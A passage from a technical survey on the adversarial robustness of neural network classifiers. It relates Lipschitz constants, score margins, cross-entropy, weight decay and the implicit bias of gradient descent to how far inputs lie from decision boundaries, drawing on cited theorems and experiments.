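Bastounis and colleagues also remark that small Lipschitz constants can "make the problem worse". Their construction does not quite support this, because the labels, and therefore the radii, do not depend on $\beta$. Only the distance between the stable and the unstable parameters shrinks.

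The rescaling argument also works without the cube. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing an ordinary network's scores by their Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network (one whose scores never change by more than the input does) with the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness. To show how little the constraint limits which labels a network can fit, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels. It reached 99.96% accuracy on those labels.

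According to Bastounis and colleagues, a gap between the classes does not help either, and the theorem supports this. Every distribution in its family has such a gap, and a loss on labels is equally low wherever in the gap the boundary lies. However, if there had to be a gap in the *scores*, with a score of at least 1 at label-1 examples and at most $-1$ at label-0 examples, the unstable network would fail because its score at every label-1 example is exactly zero.

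### Which network has the smaller norm?

Bastounis and colleagues do not work out which of their two networks a penalty on the parameters would favour, but the answer follows from their formulas. With ReLU, each of the $2n$ hidden neurons has one non-zero weight, $\pm\kappa$, and a bias of $-\kappa t/\sqrt n$. The sum of the squared hidden parameters is therefore

$$2n\kappa^2 + 2n\Big(\frac{\kappa t}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2 = 2n\kappa^2 + 2\kappa^2 t^2.$$

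The output weights are the same in both networks and do not affect the comparison.

If weight decay applies only to the weights, as in some training code, the penalty is $2n\kappa^2$ for every cube, stable or not. If it also applies to the biases, smaller cubes have smaller penalties at equal $\kappa$, and the smallest cube without errors is the unstable one, with $t = 1$. In ten dimensions, the penalty is $22\kappa^2$ for the unstable network and $24.5\kappa^2$ for the stable one.

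This advantage matters little, since the stable network can match it with a $\kappa$ about 5% smaller. At $\kappa = 0$ the score is zero everywhere, so every input gets label 1 and all the label-0 examples are misclassified. But for any positive $\kappa$, shrinking it further towards zero lowers the norm of an error-free network without changing its labels, so the penalised problem has no minimiser among these networks. The same is true over the whole ReLU architecture, since one can shrink every layer, with its biases in proportion, and keep all the labels. A hard upper limit on the parameters does not break the tie either, because suitably scaled copies of both networks satisfy it and have zero loss.

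### The margin divided by the slope

What does give stability is a limit on the slope *relative to* the size of the score. Suppose the score $s$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. An input change $\delta$ can move the score by at most $L\|\delta\|$, and to flip the label it has to move the score all the way to the threshold at zero. The robustness radius therefore satisfies

$$r(x) \ge \frac{|s(x)|}{L}.$$

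Petersen and Zech prove the two-class version this way. For a correctly classified example, the numerator is the score margin, which is the distance between the score and the threshold.

With more than two classes, the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. *Stable neural networks and connections to continuous dynamical systems* (Ehrhardt, Murari and Sherry, 2025) divides it by $2L$, because the highest score could fall by $L\|\delta\|$ while the second highest rises by as much. In Euclidean length, the two changes cannot both reach $L\|\delta\|$ at once, so *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) divides by $\sqrt2 L$ instead. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a bound of this kind for all $p$-norms.

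Rescaling does not change the ratio, because $\beta$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) make the same calculation in *LiST* for temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's scores by a constant to make its stated confidence match its accuracy. The margin and the Lipschitz constant shrink by the same factor, so the guaranteed radius stays the same.

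In the construction from the proof, the numerator is zero at every label-1 example, so the bound guarantees only that the radius is at least zero, however small $L$ is. The bound is equally uninformative for the stable network. Its score is also zero throughout its cube, so the guaranteed radius at a corner is 0, although the true radius is 0.158. Neither score indicates how deep inside the cube an input lies.

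One parameter can repair this. Add a positive bias $b$ to the output of the unstable network, leaving its hidden layer alone:

$$s(x) = b + \kappa\, s_1(x).$$

The score at every corner is now $b$ instead of zero. The boundary has moved out to where the coordinates exceed the cube by a total of $b/\kappa$. The quickest way there from a corner is to move diagonally outwards, which increases all $n$ coordinates at once, and this takes a distance of

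$$\frac{b}{\kappa\sqrt n}.$$

This is exactly what the bound gives, since the score is $b$ and the Lipschitz constant is $\kappa\sqrt n$. In the ten-dimensional example with $\kappa = 1$, a bias of 0.158 makes every example stable to changes of up to 0.05, wherever the label-0 data lie in their region. The guarantee is no longer zero, though it is about a third of the one for the larger cube.

A loss on labels gives no reason to add the bias, because the loss was already zero without it.

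### Cross-entropy on the score

The main limit of the theorem is that it concerns losses on thresholded outputs. Its class of losses is wide, and even includes cross-entropy applied to the hard labels 0 and 1, where an error costs infinity. But engineers apply cross-entropy to the score. For an example with score $s$ it is

$$\log(1 + e^{-s}) \ \text{ if the label is 1}, \qquad \log(1 + e^{s}) \ \text{ if the label is 0}.$$

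At a score of zero, both losses are $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the loss from giving each label probability 1/2. The unstable network scores zero at every label-1 example, so its loss there is $\log 2$ even though it labels all of them correctly.

This network therefore does not minimise the cross-entropy. Raising the bias $b$ from zero reduces the loss at each label-1 example at a rate of $1/2$ and increases it at each label-0 example at a rate below $1/2$. If the sample has equally many examples of each label, a small positive bias lowers the total loss. In any other sample that contains both labels, increasing $\kappa$ lowers the loss on the label-0 examples without affecting the rest. The theorem's stable network does not minimise the cross-entropy either, because its score is also zero at the corners.

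The table shows how much this changes for one distribution in the theorem's family. The label-0 examples lie at the twenty points where the coordinate axes meet the unit sphere in ten dimensions, and half of the sample has each label. Every network in the table has the hidden layer of the unstable cube, scaled by $\kappa$, and makes no errors.

| $\kappa$ | Output bias $b$ | Lipschitz constant | Average cross-entropy | Radius at label-1 points |
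|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 31.6 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.108 |
| 31.3 | 10.7 | 99 | 0.000023 | 0.108 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 3.2 million | 0.000023 | 0.000003 |

The first row is the rescaled network from the argument against regularisation. Its labels are all correct and its score is very flat, but its cross-entropy is barely lower than if it scored every input zero, so shrinking the score now increases the loss.

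The last two rows are less comforting. Their losses agree to two significant figures, but one radius is more than 30,000 times the other. The exact tie has gone, and a near-tie has replaced it. Any boundary that keeps some positive distance from every example, however tiny, can reach a cross-entropy as close to zero as one likes if the score is steep enough. Without a limit on the scale there is no minimiser either, only networks with ever lower loss, so the objective does not settle which kind of boundary training ends up with. (That depends on the path that gradient descent takes.)

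### The reply about softmax

Bastounis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They write that the forced decision "brings instabilities" however well-behaved the score is, whether the decision comes from a sign function, a threshold or softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities).

The reply is correct about decisions. A classifier that assigns both labels must have a boundary somewhere, and an example on it has a radius of zero no matter how smooth the score is. But the reply does not show that training on the score would leave the examples there. With two classes, softmax turns a score of zero into a probability of one half. Cross-entropy uses that probability rather than the predicted label, so an example on the boundary has a loss of $\log 2$, which gradient descent can reduce.

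The paper's narrower conclusion, that pruning, small weights and small Lipschitz constants "do not always warrant robustness", is better supported. It is proved for a loss on labels. For a loss on scores, it needs the qualification that a small Lipschitz constant and a low loss together do warrant robustness.

### A score loss with a limit on the slope

The guarantee takes one line. If the cross-entropy at an example is $\ell < \log 2$, then its score margin is $-\log(e^\ell - 1)$, so

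$$r(x) \ge \frac{-\log(e^{\ell} - 1)}{L}.$$

A loss of 0.1 corresponds to a margin of about 2.25. With $L = 10$ this guarantees a radius of 0.225, and with $L = 1000$ a radius of 0.00225. If the average loss is 0.01, at most a tenth of the examples can have a loss above 0.1, so the guarantee holds for at least nine tenths of them.

A Lipschitz limit that is too strict has the opposite problem. If two examples with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, their score margins add up to at most $Ld$. In the example with the axis points, the nearest corner is 1.17 away, so with $L = 1$ the average cross-entropy over such a pair cannot fall below about 0.44. Béthune and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy has a minimiser under a Lipschitz limit, but its loss is never zero. They think this is partly why 1-Lipschitz networks have a reputation for being unable to fit data.

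The strictness of the limit $L$ affects which classifier minimises the loss. When $L$ is very small, all the scores are close to zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line, so minimising it amounts to maximising the average signed score. Béthune and colleagues show that the resulting classifier can be wrong on nearly half of the data even when the classes do not overlap. When $L$ is very large, the limit stops mattering and the near-tie between stable and unstable networks returns.

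Ordinary weight decay also becomes more useful once the loss depends on scores. On the same axis-point data, the twenty hidden neurons can instead add up the absolute values of the coordinates, because $|x_i| = \max(0, x_i) + \max(0, -x_i)$. The sum is 3.16 at each corner and 1 at each axis point, so a threshold at 2.08 separates the classes. When this network is scaled to have the same cross-entropy as the third network in the table (0.032), its squared parameter norm is about 263, compared with about 2,232 for the third network. Its radius is 0.342 at every example, about three times the third network's radius of 0.108 at the corners. Weight decay was useless or slightly harmful with a loss on labels, but here it favours the more stable network, because reaching the same margins with small weights requires using them efficiently.

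The pattern in this favourable example does not hold in general. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) deals with very wide networks whose training behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. Among the functions that fit the data perfectly, the one with the smallest norm has diverging adversarial risk. That result concerns regression, and overfitting causes the divergence, whereas the cube example does not involve overfitting. Still, the result shows that the function with the smallest norm need not be stable, even when the norm is measured on the function itself, so that rescaling the weights cannot lower it.

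### What happens in trained networks

Brau and colleagues illustrate why both the margin and the Lipschitz constant matter. Around one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 around the same image, which by their formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. They also warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin may be "certifiable but useless", with correct guarantees that are close to zero.

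Limiting the weights does not always limit the slope, either. It does in a plain ReLU network, because the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. But many networks include batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output to a standard mean and spread over a batch of examples, and this can undo the shrinking caused by the weight limit. Soleymani (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proves that the Lipschitz constant of such a network can grow exponentially with depth even if no layer's weight matrix can stretch its input.

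*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) gives the most direct comparison of weight decay with a real limit on the slope. It describes a weight matrix by its singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches its input in different directions. Weight decay shrinks all the singular values by the same proportion, which is very close to the rescaling that leaves the labels unchanged. The paper's method mainly reduces the largest ones.

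One experiment compared two small CIFAR-10 networks trained to about 45% accuracy. The network trained with weight decay had an upper bound of 7618.8 on its Lipschitz constant, while the one with capped singular values had a bound of 15.2. On 2000 test images, the capped network stayed accurate under larger adversarial perturbations. It gave the correct class a lower probability on clean images, but that probability fell more slowly as the perturbations grew, as expected if its score is less sensitive to changes in the input. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, because the capped network was trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. It does show that training with ordinary weight decay can produce a network with a very large Lipschitz bound.

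These bounds are easy to misread on larger models. When Newhouse and colleagues limited a language model with 145 million parameters to a bound of 10, it predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, against 39.4% for the unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline took a bound of $10^{264}$. Dividing a margin by that number gives no useful guarantee, but the network was probably far less steep than the bound allows, since its largest activation on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The outlook is better for image classifiers. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters.

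Chiron and colleagues have evidence that constraining the slope during training does more than rescale the scores. They trained networks under different Lipschitz limits and found that confidence best matched accuracy at a limit of about 32. When they instead multiplied the scores of a finished 1-Lipschitz network, the best match came at a factor of about 1.85. If the limit only changed the scale, the two numbers would agree. Chiron and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to accuracy, which was much lower for the 1-Lipschitz network, so the limit had changed what the network learned.

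A Lipschitz limit does not always improve robustness. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), limiting the layers before the output made networks with two common kinds of output layer more robust only on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits. A loose limit had no effect because ordinary training already satisfied it.

The evidence on weight decay alone is mixed. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures how finely a network divides the space around the data into linear pieces. This measure drops late in training, around when robustness improves, and in a small network trained on MNIST it dropped earlier with stronger weight decay. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), stronger weight decay compressed the internal representations of image transformers into fewer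 dimensions, so that different features overlapped more. The paper links this overlap to adversarial vulnerability and suggests that standard regularisation may create some of that vulnerability. Both findings are indirect, since they concern quantities associated with robustness rather than the radius itself.

Part of the difficulty is that weight decay has several effects. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) reports that recent analyses of modern networks treat it more as a way to speed up and steady training than as a constraint on the solution. It also cites an adaptive version that adjusts the decay strength during training and significantly improved adversarial robustness.

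A more informative experiment would measure the margin and the slope together. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) comes close. Its training loss targets both, and the ratio of margin to estimated sensitivity on held-out images was higher than after ordinary training. But the sensitivity estimate averages over random changes to the input, and in high dimensions such changes can miss a nearby decision boundary almost every time.

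## Which of the networks that fit the data does gradient descent find?

A network with low cross-entropy may be stable or unstable, but training does not select among such networks at random. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeatedly takes a short step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It may reach some kinds of network far more readily than others, a tendency called its implicit bias. If this bias always led to stable networks, the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues would matter little in practice.

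For some networks, we know gradient descent's bias quite precisely. This bias rules out the theorem's unstable network, but on some simple data it still leads to a network that is much less stable than another of the same architecture. A different activation function can reverse this outcome on the same data.

### What gradient descent does after fitting the data

We write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, so a network with score $s_\theta(x)$ is correct on an example when $y\,s_\theta(x) > 0$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all weights and biases. A network is homogeneous if multiplying $\theta$ by any positive number $\alpha$ multiplies every score by $\alpha^L$, for some fixed $L$. A two-layer ReLU network with no bias on its output is homogeneous with $L = 2$. Scaling $\theta$ this way doesn't change the sign of any score, so the labels the network predicts depend only on the direction of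 $\theta$.

When such a network fits the data, gradient descent can always lower the cross-entropy further by raising the scores, so the parameters grow without limit. Stability depends on the direction in which they grow. Lyu and Li proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) that, for the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy with two classes, a smoothed version of the normalised margin increases over time once the loss is low enough. The normalised margin is the smallest score margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$. Ji and Telgarsky proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020) that the direction of $\theta$ converges.

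Both results cover gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Together they show that the limiting direction is a stationary point of the problem

$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, s_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every example } i.$$

"Stationary" means that the point satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These require non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

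$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x_i), \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ y_i\, s_\theta(x_i) = 1.$$

Only the examples with the smallest score margin therefore affect the limit. A KKT point need not be the smallest-norm solution, or even a local minimum, so the common statement that gradient descent "maximises the margin" is a slight simplification.

The constraint excludes the theorem's unstable network, with its scores of zero. If gradient flow fits the data, its limiting network has no training example on the boundary. A small norm even guarantees some stability. In a two-layer ReLU network, a neuron with incoming weights $w_j$ and outgoing weight $v_j$ contributes a slope of at most $|v_j|\,\|w_j\|$, which is at most $\frac12(v_j^2 + \|w_j\|^2)$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\frac12\|\theta\|^2$, and score margins of at least 1 give

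$$r(x_i) \ge \frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}.$$

Lyu and Li also connect the margin to robustness, and discuss whether longer training might improve robustness. Longer training does raise the robustness guarantee based on the margin, but the network's true robustness radius can still be far smaller than another network's.

### Why a small norm can go with a small radius

For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x$, the distance from $x$ to the boundary is exactly $|w \cdot x| / \|w\|$. If the smallest score margin is 1, the closest example is $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so among such classifiers, the one with the smallest norm has the largest radius.

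With a hidden layer, minimising the parameter norm is no longer the same as maximising the radius. The norm includes every neuron's parameters, while the radius at an example depends only on the neurons that are active there or become active nearby. Keeping the other neurons inactive around an example makes a network more stable, but it requires negative biases and larger weights to compensate for them, which increase the norm.

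Suppose the data form 100 clusters whose centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_{100}$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Fifty clusters have label $+1$, fifty have label $-1$, and they are so tight that we can treat each example as lying at its centre. Any two centres are $\sqrt2$ apart, so no classifier can have a radius above 0.707 at every example. Consider three networks:

$$s_A(x) = \sum_j y_j \max(0,\, 2\mu_j \cdot x - 1), \qquad s_B(x) = \sum_j y_j \max(0,\, \mu_j \cdot x),$$

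$$s_C(x) = \max\Big(0, \sum_{y_j = +1} \mu_j \cdot x\Big) - \max\Big(0, \sum_{y_j = -1} \mu_j \cdot x\Big).$$

Networks A and B have one neuron per cluster. Network C has one neuron per class, pointing towards the average of that class's centres. Adding 98 unused neurons to C would give it the same architecture as A and B. All three networks give every example a score of exactly $+1$ or $-1$, with the correct sign, so their cross-entropy is identical.

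| Network | Squared norm | Radius guaranteed by the norm | Actual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one neuron per cluster, with bias | 447 | 0.004 | 0.5 |
| B: one neuron per cluster, no bias | 200 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| C: one neuron per class | 28 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

(The norms assume the cheapest split between the layers, since doubling a neuron's incoming parameters and halving its outgoing weight leaves the scores unchanged.)

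The networks with smaller norms are less stable, even though a smaller norm gives a better guarantee. In network A, changing an example by less than 0.5 cannot switch on the neuron of any other cluster. In network B, all the other neurons are exactly at their switching points, so an adversary can move an example slightly towards all fifty centres of the opposite class at once. The effects on the score add up, while the length of the change grows only with the square root of the number of centres. Network C has the same weakness, and moving an example away from any centre in its own class also lowers the score.

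The best linear classifier for these data, $w = \sum_j y_j \mu_j$, has norm 10 and radius 0.1. Network C is therefore no more stable than a linear classifier, although its hidden layer could make it more stable. Among networks that fit these data equally well, a preference for small norms favours a less stable one, whereas on the axis-point data of the previous section the network with the smaller norm was more stable.

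### Proofs that gradient flow reaches fragile networks

The example compares only three networks. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved a result about every KKT point for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with both layers trained. Their training set has $m$ nearly perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, with each label given to a sizeable share of them.

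For such data there is a stable network with $m$ hidden neurons, built like network A, whose labels change only under perturbations of order $\sqrt d$. No network can improve on this order, because the inputs are only that far apart. But at every KKT point, subtracting a single vector of length of order $\sqrt{d/m}$ from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones flips the network's label on every training example. The vector is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ and depends on the data but not on the network's width or starting point, so the same vector flips the labels of every network that gradient flow could reach.

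The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which make each neuron's weights a combination of the training inputs:

$$w_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, v_j\, \sigma'_{ij}\, x_i.$$

Here $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if neuron $j$ is active at $x_i$, 0 if it is inactive, and a value between 0 and 1 at the switching point. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular, every example must have a score margin of exactly 1. Subtracting the vector from a positive example does not increase the input to any neuron with a positive outgoing weight. The first part of this move brings every neuron with a negative outgoing weight at least to its switching point, and the rest increases their combined output until the score has fallen from $1$ to $-1$ or lower.

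Vardi and colleagues drew inputs at random from a sphere in 100 to 1000 dimensions and labelled them at random. They trained until the exponential loss, a close relative of the logistic loss, was below $10^{-30}$, raising the learning rate as the gradients shrank. A single vector, much shorter than $\sqrt d$, flipped the predicted labels of all the examples whose margins were within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the sample. This held even with $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows, and changing the width from 100 to 8000 neurons barely changed the vector's length.

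The largest samples are weaker evidence that a stable alternative existed, because the construction needs one neuron per example, and with $d = 1000$ there were about 31,600 examples but only 1000 neurons. The theorem avoids this problem because it covers every width, including those at which the stable network exists.

The result also concerns training points only. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to fresh examples from $K$ Gaussian clusters, whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. If there are not too many clusters, the noise can have a standard deviation as large as 1 per coordinate, which typically puts an example about as far from its centre as the centre is from the origin. About $K \ln^2 d$ training examples are enough.

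Frei and colleagues proved that every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network then classifies nearly all fresh examples correctly, however wide the network is. But if each label has a constant share of the clusters, shifting those examples by a multiple of $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$ with length of order $\sqrt{d/K}$ flips the network's classification of nearly all of them. Yet there is a network with only $K$ neurons that classifies fresh examples correctly and withstands changes of length up to $\sqrt d/8$.

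When the clusters are tight, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is also stable to changes of order $\sqrt d$. The fragility therefore comes from how gradient flow fits the data, not from the data themselves or the sample size.

The gap in stability between the stable network and the trained one grows like $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters this is only about 3, and the unspecified constants in the theorem could cancel a factor of that size. The result is strongest for classes made up of many unrelated subgroups.

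### Feature averaging

The KKT results describe the limit of endless training and do not determine which network gradient flow reaches. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead follows ordinary gradient descent for a finite number of steps. The data form clusters with perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$ and noise of standard deviation 1. The network is a two-layer ReLU network that starts with very small weights, and only its first layer is trained.

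They proved that each positive neuron's weights end up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and likewise for the negative neurons. So gradient descent finds network C. Its accuracy on fresh examples is close to 100%, but falls close to zero under changes of order $\sqrt{d/K}$. A lack of neurons does not explain this instability, because the number of neurons in the trained networks is proportional to $K$, and a network with one neuron per cluster is stable to changes of order $\sqrt d$.

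Such a precise result requires the dimension to be at least of order $K^{10}$ and the sample size to be at least of order $K^7$. Ignoring constants, ten clusters would need ten billion dimensions. However, the same averaging appeared in a simulation with ten clusters, 3072 dimensions and 1000 examples, so it probably occurs under much weaker assumptions.

Li and colleagues also proved that gradient descent can find a stable classifier when the labels are more detailed. If the network is trained to predict which of the $K$ clusters an example belongs to, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre. Adding up the predicted probabilities of the clusters in each class then gives a two-class classifier that is stable to input changes of order $\sqrt d$.

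Li and colleagues constructed another network that has almost zero loss on the cluster labels but is still fragile at order $\sqrt{d/K}$, so fitting these labels does not by itself guarantee stability. In this case, the implicit bias of gradient descent leads it to the stable network instead.

### A different activation reverses the preference

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two-class labels and changed the neuron. In their polynomial ReLU network, each neuron contributes

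$$v\,\frac{\max(0,\, w \cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

to the score. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, a larger $p$ multiplies the ordinary contribution by the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$, raised to the power $p - 1$. A neuron that points only roughly towards an example therefore contributes very little.

Min and Vidal compared the averaging classifier with a cluster-by-cluster classifier, in which each neuron points at a single cluster centre. For tight clusters with centres of length 1, the averaging classifier fails under changes slightly longer than $1/\sqrt K$, while the cluster-by-cluster classifier with $p \ge 2$ withstands changes almost as long as $\sqrt2/2$. In the example with 100 clusters, these lengths are 0.1 and 0.707, and no classifier could exceed the second.

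The improvement arises because an adversary gains almost nothing from many small changes. Moving an example by 0.1 towards an opposing centre adds 0.1 to the output of an ordinary ReLU neuron of weight 1, but only 0.001 when $p = 3$.

Changing the activation also reverses which network has the smaller norm. In the same example, a network with one neuron per cluster needs a squared norm of 200 to reach score margins of 1, whatever the value of $p$. The averaging network needs $4 \times 50^{p/2}$, which is 28 for $p = 1$, 200 for $p = 2$ and about 1,414 for $p = 3$. The network remains homogeneous for every $p$, so a preference for small norms favours the averaging network with ordinary ReLU ($p = 1$) and the network with one neuron per cluster when $p = 3$.

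This agrees with Min and Vidal's conjecture that gradient flow from small initial weights finds the averaging classifier for $p = 1$ and the stable one for $p$ from 3 up to some limit. If $p$ is too large, nearly all the outputs and gradients vanish and training stalls. In 2024 they proved only part of the conjecture. Using the exact centres as training data, they showed that early in training, neurons already close to a class average stay close to it when $p = 1$, while no neuron outside that neighbourhood enters it when $p \ge 3$. Simulations with ten clusters in 1000 dimensions matched the full conjecture.

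Min and Vidal have since proved, in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (2025), that gradient flow on a two-layer polynomial ReLU network finds a classifier with the best possible robustness for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres, without training on adversarial examples. For these data, gradient flow has now been proved to find either a robust or a non-robust classifier, depending on the activation.

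The 2024 experiments also included real images. Using the Adam optimiser and ordinary rather than especially small initial weights, a network with 500 neurons learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. Robustness increased with $p$, and accuracy on clean test images rose slightly. The neurons did not learn individual digits, however, so the proven mechanism cannot fully explain the gain. Min and Vidal suspect that it comes from hidden features that spread over more directions. There was a similar improvement in a test on features from a pre-trained ResNet-152, with the 256 classes of the Caltech256 image collection merged into ten arbitrary groups.

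### Other optimisers and limited training time

Much practical training uses other optimisers, which can have a different bias. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, studied steepest descent, a family of algorithms that differ in how they measure the length of a step. With infinitely small steps on deep homogeneous networks, each algorithm increases its own version of the margin after it has fitted the data, and any limit is a KKT point of the corresponding margin-maximisation problem.

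For a linear classifier, an input's distance to the boundary in a given norm is its score divided by the dual norm of the weights. An algorithm that limits the largest single weight, for example, favours a large distance as measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. The choice of optimiser thus determines the kind of perturbation against which the classifier is most stable. In networks with hidden layers this correspondence can fail, as it did for Euclidean length in the example with 100 clusters.

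*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves margin results for two popular optimisers, but they would need extra assumptions to cover ReLU networks. The paper lists the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, found that even when the loss includes an adversary, both the optimisation algorithm and the architecture can significantly affect the trained network's robustness.

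Even when gradient descent is biased towards the most stable network, it may approach that network slowly. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network of two ReLU neurons trained on two points, $-1$ and $1$. This closely resembles the example of thresholds on a line, and the best threshold here is 0, with a radius of 1. Gradient descent converges to this threshold, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance after $t$ steps shrinks only like $1/\ln t$.

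Their formula for the boundary explains the slow rate. Once each neuron responds only to its own training point, the boundary is at

$$x^* = \frac{b_2 - b_1}{w_1 - w_2}.$$

The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting parameters, and the denominator grows like $\ln t$. If the constant is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the boundary is still about 0.09 from the centre after a million steps, and about 0.04 after a trillion.

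Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate "prohibitively slow", which is fair if the aim is the exact optimum. The example shows that the network reached in a realistic number of steps can differ noticeably from the limit of endless training. It does not show that stopping early produces a fragile network, because a boundary 0.09 from the centre still leaves a radius of 0.91 out of a possible 1. Vardi and colleagues also found convergence slow, and had to keep raising the learning rate to get near a KKT point.

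### The preference for flat minima

The margin theorems assume infinitely small steps. Larger steps also bias gradient descent towards flatter minima. Near a minimum, the loss resembles a bowl. If the bowl curves too sharply for the step size $\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last and gradient descent leaves the minimum. It can settle only where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters, is at most $2/\eta$.

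Researchers call a minimum that can hold gradient descent in this way a stable minimum, where "stable" refers to training and not to the network's labels. In *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how well two-layer ReLU networks at such minima predict new data. They considered regression with squared loss on noisy data, including networks that do not fit every point.

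Flatness makes the gap between training error and population error go to zero as the sample grows, but extremely slowly in high dimensions. In the worst case, the error shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, up to a constant. Halving that bound takes about 45 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about $10^{15}$ times as much in 100. This problem does not arise for networks with small weight norms.

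Liang and colleagues trace the difference to what they call "neural shattering". A neuron affects the curvature of the training loss only through the examples that activate it. In high dimensions it is easy to find a direction that isolates a few examples, so a neuron pointing in that direction can have very large weights while the minimum stays flat. In one of their experiments, gradient descent with a large learning rate produced many such neurons and a mean squared error of about 1.105, compared with about 0.055 with an explicit penalty on the squared weights.

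The paper's mechanism is relevant to stability because neurons with large weights can make the output very steep where few examples lie, and a preference for flat minima does little to prevent this. That preference is likely to do even less in separable classification, because the curvature of the cross-entropy shrinks as the loss approaches zero. However, the paper does not measure robustness radii, and a large regression error is not the same as a nearby decision boundary.

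*A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) connects large steps with the margin results. It studies a very small ReLU network on three points that no linear classifier can separate, with step sizes at and beyond the edge of this kind of stability. The limit it identifies still satisfies the KKT conditions, but training from some starting points never reaches it.

### From two layers to deep networks

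Lyu and Li's version of the margin theorem also covers deep fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, not just two-layer ones. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result to networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in modern architectures. This extension assumes that the network is nearly homogeneous and that training has already separated the data strongly enough.

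Vardi, Frei, Li and their colleagues prove that KKT points give fragile networks, but only for two-layer ReLU networks on nearly perpendicular points or clusters. Min and Vidal's favourable theorem has the same limits, with a different activation. If a deep network's parameters approach a KKT point, we cannot tell from this alone whether the network's radius is large or small.

The evidence for deep networks is experimental. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10, either with all ten classes or with the classes merged into two. They then converted the ten-class network's outputs into a two-class score, so that both networks performed the same task. On both datasets, the network trained on ten classes stayed more accurate as the adversarial changes to the images grew.

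Feature averaging predicts this, but detailed labels could also improve robustness in other ways. Li and colleagues found averaging in the weights on CIFAR-10, but they had trained only the last two layers, on top of features from an already trained network. Those layers closely resemble the network in the theorem. The experiment does not show that the earlier layers of a deep network also average their features, or that such averaging explains the small perturbations that fool image classifiers.

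## When does fitting the data force a network to be unstable?

In the results on cubes and on clusters, a stable network with the same architecture fitted the data as well as the unstable one, so better training could in principle have found the stable one. Some problems have no such stable network. The network may be too small to fit the data stably, it may have too few parameters to fit noisy labels, or every stable network may have a higher loss.

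### Labels that alternate too often for a fixed network

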